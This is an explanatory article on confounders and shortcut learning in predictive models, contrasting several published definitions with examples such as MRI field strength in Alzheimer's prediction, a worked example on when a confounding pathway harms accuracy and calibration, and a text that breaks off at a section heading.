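# Confounders in predictive models: the alternative prediction pathway and when it breaks generalisation

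## What does it mean for a predictive model to generalise?

A predictive model is a rule that takes measurements of a person, an image or a text and guesses something unknown, such as whether a patient will develop a disease or which animal a photograph shows. Developers usually collect examples whose answers they already know and use an algorithm to find a rule that fits them. But a rule can fit the examples for reasons that hold only among those examples, and then it fails on the cases it was built for. One source of this failure is confounders, which are variables outside the task that affect the measurements and happen to correlate with the answer. Explaining exactly when they do harm requires some terms from machine learning and from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from associations.

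### Inputs, outcomes and risk

A predictive model is a function f that takes an input X and returns a prediction ŷ = f(X) of the outcome y. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, X might be an MRI scan of a person's brain and y whether that person later developed the disease.

The letter c stands for an extraneous variable, one that is neither the input nor the outcome but may be related to both. *Identifying confounders in deep-learning-based model predictions using DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation and gives the example of a scanner's magnetic field strength. In one dataset, most of the participants who developed Alzheimer's had been scanned at 3 Tesla and most of the controls at 1.5 Tesla. The scans contained information about the field strength, even though nobody wanted a model that detected it.

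Training needs a score for each guess. A loss function ℓ(ŷ, y) supplies one: zero for a perfect guess, and more the worse the guess. For a yes-or-no outcome the simplest loss is 0 when the guess is right and 1 when it is wrong. For a quantity such as age, developers often use the squared error, so that missing by ten years costs a hundred times as much as missing by one. The average loss over all the cases that could arise is the risk of the model:

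R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), y)]

where E denotes the average over the distribution of X and y. Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has all the cases. Training therefore puts in its place the average over the n examples at hand, the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and the algorithm looks for the f that makes it as small as possible. This is empirical risk minimisation, and most of the models discussed below come from some version of it. When the examples come from several hospitals or several countries, the usual practice, as Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, describe it, is simply to pool them and minimise the loss on the pool.

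Empirical risk measures the size of a model's errors, not how the model reached its answers. Two rules that make the same errors on the sample have the same empirical risk, even if one depends on brain tissue and the other on the scanner. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* that, in models that estimate age from molecular data, minimising average error does not separate causal signals from non-causal ones.

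### Why a held-out test set can miss the fault

A flexible enough model can reach a very low empirical risk by memorising its training examples, but memorising them doesn't help it predict new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. The standard precaution is to split the data at random, train on one part, and measure the loss on the other. A model that has only memorised the first part will do badly on the second.

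This check works because the random split ensures that both parts follow the same distribution. The split also limits what the check can find, since any regularity that runs through the whole sample will appear in both the training and test parts, and a model that depends on it will pass.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the arrangement, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were rather than what they looked like. At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying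 the objects by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on pictures of the original kind could distinguish between these rules, but pictures with objects of random size would have ruled out pixel-counting.

More test data of the same kind would not have helped either. The loss on a held-out set estimates the risk under the distribution that produced the sample, and a larger set only makes that estimate more precise. In the Alzheimer's example, if the developers hold out a fifth of the participants at random, most of the held-out patients will also have been scanned on the 3 Tesla scanner.

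### The training sample and the population of interest

Let S be the distribution from which the training sample is drawn, and T the distribution in the population of interest, meaning the people, images or texts the developers intend to apply the model to. A model f then has a risk under each distribution, R_S(f) and R_T(f). A held-out test set estimates R_S(f), but the model's users care about R_T(f).

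Authors use the word "generalise" whether or not the new cases follow the distribution of the training data. Paul and colleagues call the first case in-distribution generalisation and the second out-of-distribution generalisation. Confounders cause problems for out-of-distribution generalisation, so "generalisation" here means that the model performs as well in the population of interest as it did when its developers tested it on data like the training sample.

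Distribution shift is any difference between S and T. For example, suppose half of a collection of animal photographs shows cows, and grass appears in 95% of the cow photographs but only 5% of the others (these numbers are invented). The rule "grass means cow" is right 95% of the time on this collection, and about 95% of the time on any random part of it. On a set of beach photographs, where half again show cows but none show grass, the rule misses every cow and is right only half the time. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same failure in real image classifiers, which can fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

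In this example, the kind of picture has changed, and with it the relation between background and animal, but the cows have not. This is a covariate shift, a change in the distribution of X. A model that depended on the animal itself would have been just as accurate on the new pictures. Concept shift is a change in the distribution of y given X. Reddy and colleagues mention models that predict which households receive food stamps. US states have different eligibility rules, so two households with identical attributes can have different outcomes in different states. No choice of features within X will make one fixed rule right everywhere.

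Shifts happen over time as well as between places, and *Clarifying questions about “risk factors”* (Schooling and Jones, 2018) gives an example of each. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza activity from internet searches, became inaccurate, possibly because the relation between search terms and illness changed and the model did not. The Framingham score, which estimates a healthy person's ten-year risk of heart disease, often needs recalibration to give correct absolute risks in a new population. Schooling and Jones attribute the general problem to correlations between the predictors and the true causes of disease, which may differ between populations. To judge which correlations are likely to hold in a new setting, one has to ask how they arose.

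### Forks, chains and colliders

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Three arrangements of three variables explain most of the associations that matter here. For each arrangement, we need to know what happens when we condition on the middle variable, which means comparing only cases that share the same value of it or adjusting for it statistically.

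In a fork, one variable causes two others. In an example from *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026), income affects both diet and exercise (diet ← income → exercise). People who exercise little will then tend to eat less healthily, even if neither habit influences the other. This association disappears among people with the same income.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a middle variable, called a mediator. For example, exercise lowers cholesterol, which reduces the risk of a heart attack (exercise → cholesterol → heart attack). The association between exercise and heart attacks here reflects a real effect. Conditioning on cholesterol removes the part of that effect that runs through it, so exercise looks less useful than it is.

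In both forks and chains, the two end variables are associated, and conditioning on the middle variable removes the association. We therefore cannot tell from measurements of the three variables alone whether the middle one is a common cause or a mediator. We also need outside knowledge of how the values came about.

A collider reverses the pattern. Its middle variable is a common effect of two causes, which may be unrelated until we condition on it. Glymour's example comes from the early months of COVID-19, when tests went mainly to the severely ill and to healthcare workers (severe illness → test ← healthcare work). A tested person who did not work in healthcare had probably been tested because of severe illness. Among people with test results, healthcare work therefore appeared to protect against severe disease. Reddy and colleagues state that conditioning on any later consequence of the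 common effect can have the same result.

Collider associations are easy to create by accident, because choosing whom to include in a dataset is a form of conditioning. A training sample of hospital patients or volunteers may contain associations that do not exist in the wider population.

### The epidemiologist's confounder, and why prediction differs

In epidemiology, a confounder is a variable that distorts an estimate of a causal effect, typically because it is a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. The traditional definition, given in the MR Dictionary (a glossary for genetic epidemiology), is a variable that is associated with the exposure, is associated with the outcome given the exposure, and does not lie on the causal path between them. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, consider the purely associational version of this definition inadequate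 because adjusting for some variables that satisfy it introduces bias where there was none. They propose that a variable measured before the exposure is a confounder if it belongs to a minimal set of variables that removes all confounding when adjusted for.

A 1986 comparison of kidney stone treatments, which Glymour retells, illustrates the distortion. Open surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones, against 86.7% for a less invasive procedure through the skin, and 73.0% of large stones, against 68.8%. Yet its success rate over all patients was lower, at 78.0% against 82.6%, because doctors had chosen open surgery mostly for large stones and the less invasive procedure mostly for small ones, which are easier to clear. Stone size is the centre of a fork because it affects both the choice of treatment and its success. If we apply both treatments' success rates to the same mix of stones (51% small,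 as in the whole study), the overall rate is about 83% for open surgery and about 78% for the less invasive procedure. This comparison gives a better estimate of the causal effect, provided that stone size was the only confounder.

Suppose we want only to forecast whether a patient's stone will clear, and we know the treatment but not the size of the stone. For a patient who had the less invasive procedure in that study, the right forecast is 82.6%, and the adjusted figure of 78% would be less accurate. The association between treatment and outcome is misleading about the treatment's effect, but it is useful for prediction as long as doctors keep assigning treatments in the same way. At a hospital that had the same mix of stones but assigned treatments at random, a forecast of 82.6% would be nearly five points too high.

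Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, explain how this difference affects the choice of variables, using blood clots in cancer patients as an example. To predict who will have a clot, doctors can use D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has begun, because a predictor does not have to cause the outcome. To estimate how far chemotherapy raises the risk, they must adjust for tumour size, which affects both the decision to treat and the risk of a clot, and leave out platelet count, which is a mediator.

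On these grounds, Schooling and Jones hold that confounding is "not relevant for predictive models", and Paul and colleagues advise caution with the word when nobody has specified a causal quantity to estimate. This seems right under the causal definition, because a forecast doesn't estimate an effect that a third variable could distort. But the kidney stone forecast still fails at the other hospital, and Schooling and Jones themselves report failures of prediction in Google Flu Trends and the Framingham score. For a predictive model, the harm has to be poor performance in the population of interest, which is why Rane and colleagues reserve the word "confounder" for a variable whose use keeps the model from generalising to its intended application.

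### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Three measures of performance recur in the evidence on confounded models. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, gives the example that when a score is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients with a 10% predicted risk of death die.

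A model can rank patients correctly and still get their risks wrong. If it predicts double each patient's true risk, the ranking and the AUC are unaffected, but every probability is wrong. Testing on held-out data may do little to reveal this, because development and internal validation target exactly the same population (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024). Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends directly on how common the outcome is. A model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate where 5% of people have the disease and 80% accurate where 20% do, so a fall in accuracy between two populations is not by itself evidence of a confounder.

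## What is a confounder of a predictive model?

The paper in which Rane and colleagues define a confounder exists in three versions, and the definition changes from one to the next. In the earliest, from September 2023, a variable c is a confounder of a model that predicts y from X if four conditions hold:

1. c is extraneous to the task.
2. X encodes c, meaning that one can predict c from X better than chance.
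3. c is associated with y.
4. The pathway that c creates, X ↤ c ↦ y, prevents the model from generalising to its intended application.

A variable is a potential confounder if the input encodes it and it is associated with the outcome, but nobody yet knows whether using it does harm.

### The 2023 definition, condition by condition

Rane and colleagues do not explain what makes a variable extraneous, and this condition requires more judgement than the others. Neuroimaging researchers typically control for two to five variables, such as age, sex, education and the volume inside the skull. Rane and colleagues consider it poor study design to use the same list every time, because the right list depends on the research question and on how the dataset came about. In one of their experiments, a neural network predicted people's sex from MRI scans, and its last layers contained information about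 total brain volume. In their view, brain volume could be a confounder or part of the explanation, depending on why one wants to predict sex from a scan.

Encoding is a much weaker condition. An image can encode the scanner's field strength even if the value isn't written in the image and no radiologist can see it. *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018) points out that images from a 3 Tesla scanner should have a better signal-to-noise ratio than images from a 1.5 Tesla scanner. A difference of that kind is enough for a flexible model to tell them apart.

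The association between c and y only has to exist in the data. It may reflect biology, as when older people develop a disease more often, or merely how participants were recruited.

Rane and colleagues write a prediction task as X ↦ y, where the barred arrow ↦ is the mathematical sign for "maps to". The arrows in X ↤ c ↦ y likewise mean that c helps to predict both X and y, not that c causes either one. Field strength does affect an MRI scan, but it does not give anyone Alzheimer's disease, so the causal diagram scan ← field strength → Alzheimer's would be false. The barred arrows represent only two associations. Because associations run both ways, the scan also helps to predict the field strength. A model can therefore infer c from X and use it to guess y, without ever receiving c as a separate number.

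The fourth condition depends on the "intended application", which Rane and colleagues illustrate with age. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, but older people have more shrinkage anyway, so a model could diagnose every older participant with the disease and be right fairly often. They object that such a model "would not be clinically valid". It's less obvious that it would fail to generalise. In a clinic with the same mix of ages and diagnoses as the training sample, it would keep its measured accuracy, but doctors could get the same information from a date of birth.

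The definition covers this complaint if we specify the application more precisely. If doctors want to find the people with Alzheimer's among patients of the same age, then age does not predict the diagnosis in the population of interest, and the model does no better than chance there. Whether age is a confounder therefore depends on which people the model is supposed to tell apart.

### Field strength and Alzheimer's disease

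The scanner example comes from *MRI Field Strength Predicts Alzheimer's Disease*, a conference paper by Thibeau-Sutre, Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues (2022). They used data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which researchers have used extensively to predict which patients with early symptoms will develop dementia. They showed that ignoring field strength can bias the performance of a deep-learning model that takes these MRI scans as input, and discussed ways to overcome the problem. According to Rane and colleagues, the model came to use field strength as a proxy for the disease because the 3 Tesla scans were mostly of patients.

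The direction of this imbalance is best treated as unconfirmed, because it is reversed in another sample from ADNI. *Feature robustness and sex differences in MRI-based Alzheimer's detection* (2022) gives that sample's composition. Among patients with mild cognitive impairment, 72% of those whose condition progressed had 1.5 Tesla scans, against 47% of those who remained stable. These scans were also more common among people who already had Alzheimer's (52%) than among healthy participants (34%). The two studies may have selected different participants, so these figures do not show that Rane and colleagues are wrong.

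An imbalance in either direction is unsurprising given ADNI's history. *Reproducible evaluation* reports that most participants in ADNI's first phase had 1.5 Tesla scans, while later phases used 3 Tesla scanners. If the phases also differed in who joined or in how long researchers followed them, field strength would become associated with diagnosis even though neither affects the other.

The direction makes no difference to the definition. Take the rule "a 1.5 Tesla scan means that the patient will progress" and apply it to the 514 patients with mild cognitive impairment in the second sample. The rule is right about 184 of the 254 who progressed and 138 of the 260 who did not, which makes 63% overall, without any information about the brain. In *Reproducible evaluation*, linear classifiers that used the content of the scans had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates in the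 two groups) of between 60% and 71% on the same task, depending on the type of features and the field strength. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but field strength alone gives an accuracy in the same range.

At a hospital with only a 3 Tesla scanner, the rule will predict that nobody progresses and will miss every patient who does. Field strength meets all four conditions for a model that works this way: it is extraneous, the scans encode it, it is associated with the outcome in the sample, and it causes the model to fail at the hospital.

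### How the definition changed in 2024

The second version, *DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues, March 2024), drops the fourth condition. It defines a confounder as any extraneous variable that is encoded in the input and associated with the outcome. It separately defines a model as "confounded" by c if the model uses the pathway through c to predict y.

This separates a property of the data from a property of the model, whereas the 2023 wording combines them. It also makes the definition easier to apply, because a researcher can examine the dataset and the trained model without knowing the population in which the model will be used.

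A drawback of the March 2024 definition is that calling a model confounded no longer implies any harm. Rane and colleagues still describe a confounded model as not clinically useful, which is fair for the scanner. But a model could predict better by using an association that is just as strong in the clinic as in the training sample, and it would still be confounded under this definition.

In the third version, which appeared at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2024, Rane, Kim and colleagues no longer formally define a confounder. They observe that c can influence the predictions either as a confounder, which they now draw with ordinary causal arrows as X ← c → y, or as a mediator, X → c → y. Their method is meant to detect the influence of c in both cases, "irrespective of the direction of causality". They also changed the title from identifying "confounders" to identifying "potential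 confounders".

This is the most cautious of the three positions, and it is hard to fault on its own terms, since forks and chains produce the same pattern of associations. But it doesn't settle whether c is a confounder or a crucial feature. Rane and colleagues say that researchers must combine the result with a causal graph of their application to decide. They warn that controlling for a variable that is not a confounder can introduce an artificial bias into the data.

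These changes affected how Rane and colleagues describe one of their results. They trained a network to distinguish chronic alcohol users from non-users by their brain scans, in a sample of 12,000 people from the UK Biobank, a British health study. The network performed poorly, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how much of the outcome a model accounts for) of 2.6%, and most of the people it labelled as chronic users were men. Sex scored 0.35 on Rane and colleagues' 0-to-1 measure of a variable's influence on the predictions. The abstracts of the first two versions call sex "a significant confounder" because of this score, while the MICCAI abstract describes the same score as "a strong influence of sex on the predictions".

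Only the later description is accurate. Under the 2023 definition, sex would be a confounder only if using it kept the network from generalising, and the experiment did not measure that. If men are also more likely than women to drink heavily in the population of interest, the network's reliance on sex may not reduce its accuracy there.

### Definitions by other authors

*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) adapted the word to prediction before Rane and colleagues did. Rao and colleagues found no precise definition in neuroimaging, where researchers often used "confound" for any uninteresting variable that affects brain images, without considering how it relates to the outcome. They propose that a confound is a variable that affects the image data and whose association with the outcome in the sample is not representative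 of the population of interest. In their example, a model should predict a clinical score equally well for men and women. Gender is a confound if men have higher scores than women in the training sample but there is no such difference in the population. If the population has the same difference, the sample is unbiased and gender is not a confound, no matter how strongly it affects the images.

Like Rane and colleagues' first definition, this one compares a sample with a population, but it locates the fault in the sample. Researchers can therefore apply it before training a model, as long as they know how c and y are related in the population. That knowledge is often missing, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may not know whether the association exists in the population.

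Read literally, the definition also counts some variables as confounds even when the training data contain no association between them and the outcome for a model to exploit. Suppose a disease is more common in men, and researchers recruit equal numbers of men and women with and without it. Gender and disease are then related in the population but not in the sample, so the sample association is unrepresentative and gender is a confound. Rao and colleagues avoid this case by concentrating on variables that are independent of the outcome in the population, for which a balanced sample is also representative.

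*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) defines a confounder as a variable that causes spurious associations between the features and the outcome, and uses a causal diagram to identify such variables. In its example, a smartphone study, a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease from how people walk. Both the disease and gender affect walking, since men are taller on average and take longer steps. Men are also more likely to have the disease. Gender is therefore a common cause of the features and the outcome, and produces an association between them in addition to the one the disease produces.

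Chaibub Neto adds a second way that age can become associated with disease. Younger people are more likely to join a smartphone study because they are more comfortable with the technology, and people with the disease are more likely to join because they are more motivated. Joining is therefore a collider, and because the dataset contains only people who joined, age and disease become associated through recruitment as well as biology. So a confounder in his sense can be associated with the outcome partly because of how the study recruited participants.

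He also explains that if most patients in a sample are men and most controls are women, a classifier that detects only gender will mislead its developers by passing a held-out test, even if the disease is equally common in men and women. In one of his simulations, the disease had no effect on the features but correlated at 0.6 with a confounder that did affect them, and the classifier still reached an AUC of about 0.75.

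The word "spurious" in this definition is ambiguous, because it can mean that an association is not causal or that it will not last. In the Parkinson's example, gender is a risk factor, so the association it creates between gait and disease should also exist outside the study. Chaibub Neto still counts gender as a confounder, because he wants to measure how much an algorithm has learned about the disease itself. He notes that a variable such as age can be clinically relevant but irrelevant for that purpose.

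The strictly causal definition is narrower. Paul and colleagues require a common cause of X and Y, as in epidemiology, and express the distortion that it produces as

P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x))

where the left side is the distribution of Y among cases that happen to have X = x, and the right side is the distribution that would result if someone intervened to set X to x.

This inequality is informative when X is a treatment, but much less so when X is a scan and Y is a disease. Altering a scan does not change whether the patient is ill, so the right side is the overall frequency of the disease. The two sides therefore differ whenever the scan has any diagnostic use, even if there is no third variable. Paul and colleagues make a related point about predicting age from molecular data, where age plausibly affects the molecules rather than the reverse.

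Some researchers use a separate term, "dataset bias", for dependencies between what a model has learned and attributes such as the tissue a sample came from or the machine that processed it. Dependence on MRI field strength would be an example. The same attribute can therefore be called a confounder in a causal analysis and a source of bias to mitigate in a predictive one.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, do without causes altogether. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part, according to what each contributes in training and in deployment:

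In training: P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)

In deployment: P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

The spurious part carries information about the outcome that the core part lacks, but only during training. Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on the spurious part. The definition applies to parts of the input X, not to outside variables such as field strength, but one can apply it to such a variable by considering the trace it leaves in X.

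The requirement for deployment is strict, because an association that weakens without vanishing does not qualify. The requirement for training excludes more than one might expect. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, an object's shape fully determines which of the two it is, so its location adds no information once the shape is known, even in the training pictures. Location is therefore not a spurious feature under this definition, although it is the feature the network learned to use.

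### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each definition to four invented cases to determine whether the scanner, or age, is a confounder (for Tanaka and colleagues, whether its trace in the image is a spurious feature). S is the training sample and T is the population of interest. In the scanner cases, field strength is related to diagnosis in S but not in T, and the signs of disease in the brain are informative but imperfect. In the age cases, age affects both the brain and the risk of disease.

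| Definition | Scanner; the model uses it | Scanner; the model ignores it | Age, equally associated with disease in S and T; the model uses it | Age, more strongly associated with disease in S than in T; the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rane and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Only if the model fails as a result |
| Rane and colleagues, March 2024 | Yes | Yes, but the model is not confounded | Yes | Yes |
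| Rao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chaibub Neto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tanaka and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but no shortcut learning | No | No |

People disagree about age mostly because they use predictive models for different purposes. A researcher testing whether brain scans contain a sign of a disease has to control for age, even if age predicts the disease equally well everywhere, because otherwise a good result might show only that the model can infer age from the scans. Chaibub Neto's definition is better for that purpose. If the goal is accurate prediction for future patients, there is no reason to stop the model from using age, as long as the association between age and the disease will hold for those patients.

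Rane and colleagues have both purposes. They introduce confounders as an obstacle to discovering relationships between the brain and behaviour, and then, in 2023, define them by a failure to generalise. This may be why they found the fourth condition unnecessary. But it is the condition that matters for judging when a model will fail in use, because any definition without a population of interest will include variables that do no damage.

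### Presence, use and harm

Much of the confusion over confounders comes from treating three separate claims as one: that the pathway exists, that a model uses it, and that using it does harm.

A confounder c is present in the data if X encodes c and c is associated with y. Rane and colleagues describe an earlier test for this in simpler models. Researchers use the same analysis to predict c from X and y from c, and treat c as a potential confounder if both predictions succeed. The test doesn't require knowing what the final model does.

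A confounder's presence in the sample does not establish that a particular trained model uses it, because two models that learn from the same sample can rely on different things. *Reproducible evaluation* measured its classifiers' accuracy separately at each field strength. A model that relied only on field strength would give every patient at a given field strength the same prediction, so its balanced accuracy there would be exactly 50%. The classifiers did better than that at both field strengths, so they must have used something else in the scans. They may also have used field strength when the two groups were combined.

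A model's use of a confounder does not establish that the confounder harms its predictions, because harm depends on both the model and the population. Rao and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic data, giving a model both an image feature and the confounder as inputs. The confounder was correlated with the outcome in the training sample but not in the population. The model predicted the population as well as one trained on an unbiased sample when it had the right mathematical form, but did much worse when it had the wrong form.

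To measure harm, we need something to compare the model with. Let f be the trained model, and let g be the best model, judged by its risk in T, that the same developers could have trained on the same sample without using c. Then the use of c does harm if

R_T(f) > R_T(g)

This inequality restates the fourth condition but is not Rane and colleagues' own formulation, and the two can give different answers. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on data like its training sample and 80% accurate in the population of interest, while the best model without c is 75% accurate on both. The first model's accuracy drops, so in the ordinary sense it has not generalised. But replacing it with the model without c would lower accuracy in the population of interest further, so c is not a confounder under the inequality. Comparing the models within T also avoids attributing to c a fall in accuracy that comes only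 from a change in how common the disease is.

This restatement has its own difficulties. The answer can depend on the loss function, because c can harm a model's predicted probabilities but not its ranking of patients. An average over the whole population can also hide harm to a group within it. And it is not always clear what it means for a model to avoid using c. For field strength, it means that the prediction should stay the same if the same person is scanned again in a scanner with a different field strength. Age is harder to define this way, because nobody can change a patient's age while keeping everything else about the brain the same.

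Tanaka and colleagues' experiment comes close to measuring both sides of the inequality. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a numerical problem, using features of the values that the problem produces. Both algorithms use only the order of those values, so the researchers could stretch and compress the values in the test problems, keeping their order, without changing the right answers. The exact spacing of the values is c here, and the altered problems are the population of interest, though an artificial one.

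A model with access to all the features had an R² of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the altered ones (1 is perfect prediction). A model restricted to features that the alteration cannot affect scored 0.45 on both, and one that received only the ranks of the values scored 0.66 on both. Using the spacing therefore made predictions much worse on the altered problems. But the model that used it had the highest score on the original problems, so a developer who tested only on those would have chosen it.

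## When does the alternative pathway break generalisation?

Whether a model's use of c does harm depends on how closely c tracks the outcome in the training sample and in the population of interest, and on how well the rest of the input predicts the outcome. An invented example with only two signals shows how these factors interact, and we can calculate everything in it exactly.

### A worked example

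Let the outcome y be 1 (ill) or 0 (healthy) with equal probability. The input X consists of two yes-or-no variables, s and c. The real signal s, such as a visible sign of the disease, agrees with y 80% of the time in every population. The extraneous variable c, such as the type of scanner, agrees with y with probability ρ, which may differ between populations. We assume s and c are independent given y, meaning that among patients with the same outcome, c does not help to predict s.

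Bayes' rule then gives the odds of illness as a product of two ratios, one for each signal:

P(y = 1 | s, c) / P(y = 0 | s, c) = [P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0)] × [P(c | y = 1) / P(c | y = 0)]

Suppose ρ = 0.9 in the training sample, and take a patient with s = 1 and c = 0. The first ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the second is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, so the odds of illness are 4 to 9 and the probability is 4/13, or about 0.31. The best guess is "healthy", even though the patient has the real sign of the disease. For a patient with s = 0 and c = 1, the probability is 0.69 and the best guess is "ill". When s and c agree, the best guess matches both. So the rule that makes the fewest errors in training always gives the same answer as c. It is right 90% of the time in the training sample, while a rule that uses s alone is right 80%.

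Because the first rule always matches c, its accuracy in any other population equals ρ in that population. Its accuracy is 50% where c is unrelated to y, and 10% where the association is reversed so that c agrees with y only 10% of the time. The rule that uses s alone is 80% accurate in every population.

The break-even point is therefore ρ = 0.8 in the population of interest. If ρ is 0.85 there, the model's accuracy is five points below its training level but still five points above that of the rule that uses s alone. Below 0.8, using c makes the model less accurate than that rule. If we score the model's probabilities by squared error instead of measuring accuracy, the break-even point is about 0.75, because the probabilities still depend on s even though the answers do not.

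In every population, the model is right about every patient whose c matches the outcome and wrong about all the others. Changing ρ only changes how many patients are in each group. Rao and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real brain scans. They predicted scores on a short cognitive test that doctors use to assess dementia, and trained some models on samples in which men scored higher than women. These models' errors shifted in favour of low-scoring women and high-scoring men, compared with the errors of models trained on unbiased samples, even though the basic model was not given gender as an input.

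*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) used real texts to create a situation close to the worked example. One classifier predicted whether readers had found a book review helpful, and another whether a plot description belonged to a thriller or a romance. The researchers made a fifth of the labels wrong, which limited how well they could be predicted from the text itself. They then inserted marker words that agreed with the label for 70% of the texts in one half of the training data and 90% in the other half. On new texts with the same mixture, both classifiers were 81% accurate. When the markers always pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell to 12% for the reviews and 15% for the plots. A rule that used only the markers would have scored 80% and then 0%, so the classifiers had learned something close to that rule.

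The quality of the real signal matters as much as the strength of the association. In the worked example, the best rule follows c if ρ in training is higher than the accuracy of s. A weaker s therefore makes the best rule more likely to follow c, even if c has not changed. Grunenwald and colleagues observed this effect when they increased the share of wrong labels without changing the markers, which further reduced accuracy under reversed markers.

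They found a similar pattern in biographies, where the classifier had to choose between one mostly male and one mostly female profession. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one set of training biographies and 80% of another, and the researchers reversed the association for the test. Accuracy averaged 28% for five pairs of similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58% for five pairs of dissimilar ones, such as rapper and nurse. This may be because the rest of a biography is less useful for telling similar professions apart. But results varied a lot within each group, and the researchers say similarity does not fully explain how much the classifiers relied on gender.

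### A fault that accuracy does not reveal

Now suppose that ρ = 0.7 in training. The ratio for c is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which is smaller than the ratio of 4 for s. The model therefore follows s when the two signals disagree, so the confounder c never changes its answer, and the model is 80% accurate in every population.

The table compares the probability of illness that each model has learned with the true probability in a population where c is unrelated to y.

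| Real signal s | Extraneous variable c | Model trained with ρ = 0.9 | Model trained with ρ = 0.7 | True probability if c is unrelated to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In that population, every patient with s = 1 has an 80% chance of being ill. The model trained with ρ = 0.7 gives half of them a probability of 0.90 and the other half 0.63, depending on scanner type, which is no longer related to illness. If a clinic treats everyone with a predicted probability above 70%, half of the patients with the sign will go untreated, although their risk is the same as that of the treated half.

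Several common checks would miss this problem. Accuracy stays at 80%. The AUC falls from 0.86 on data like the training sample to 0.80, but s alone also achieves 0.80, so by this measure the model is no worse than one without c. The model's average confidence, about 77%, is close to its accuracy because overconfidence in half of the predictions nearly cancels underconfidence in the other half. A calibration check would detect the problem, because only 80% of the patients with a predicted probability of 0.90 would be ill.

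### The conditions for harm

In the worked example, the pathway through c damages predictions only when four conditions hold:

1. The input encodes c.
2. In the training sample, c adds information about y beyond what the rest of the input provides.
3. The trained model is sensitive to c.
4. The population of interest differs from the training sample in a way that affects the pathway.

The first condition is easy to meet when data come from several sources. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a paper about a software library for testing text classifiers on such data, recount an experiment called "Name That Dataset", in which a neural network learned to identify the dataset that an image came from. Modern networks do this with high accuracy. Tan and colleagues split a prediction that relies on such traces into two steps, which for a c with separate values is

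P(y | trace) = Σ P(y | c) × P(c | trace)

where the trace is whatever part of the input does not depend on y, and the sum runs over the values of c. The model first infers c from the trace and then applies the frequency of the outcome at that value of c. Either step can go wrong in a new population.

The second condition is stricter than an association between c and y. If s always agreed with y, c could be strongly associated with y and still not change the best prediction for anyone. In practice, a trained model can use c even when this condition isn't met. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, shape alone determined the answer, but the network learned to use location because of how networks learn.

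A visible trace does little damage if it is not associated with the outcome. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same arrangement, but 0.79 on images where half of the cats and half of the dogs had the watermark. Networks trained on images balanced in this way scored 0.89 on both test sets. The watermark was just as common in their training images, but it gave no information about the animal.

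Sensitivity, the third condition, means that the prediction would change if c changed and everything else stayed the same. The rule that uses s alone is not sensitive to c, so its accuracy does not change. Tan and colleagues prove a general version of this for a c that is a common cause of the input and the outcome. Under their assumptions, a model that is not sensitive to c has the same risk however the relation between c and y changes, provided that the overall frequency of the outcome stays the same. If that frequency changes, the model's accuracy can change too.

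For the fourth condition, it helps to write the joint distribution of the three variables as a product:

P(X, y, c) = P(c) × P(y | c) × P(X | y, c)

The factors describe how common each value of c is, how c relates to the outcome, and how c appears in the input. Any difference between the training sample and the population of interest must involve at least one of these factors, and its effect on the model depends heavily on which ones differ.

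### A change in how common c is

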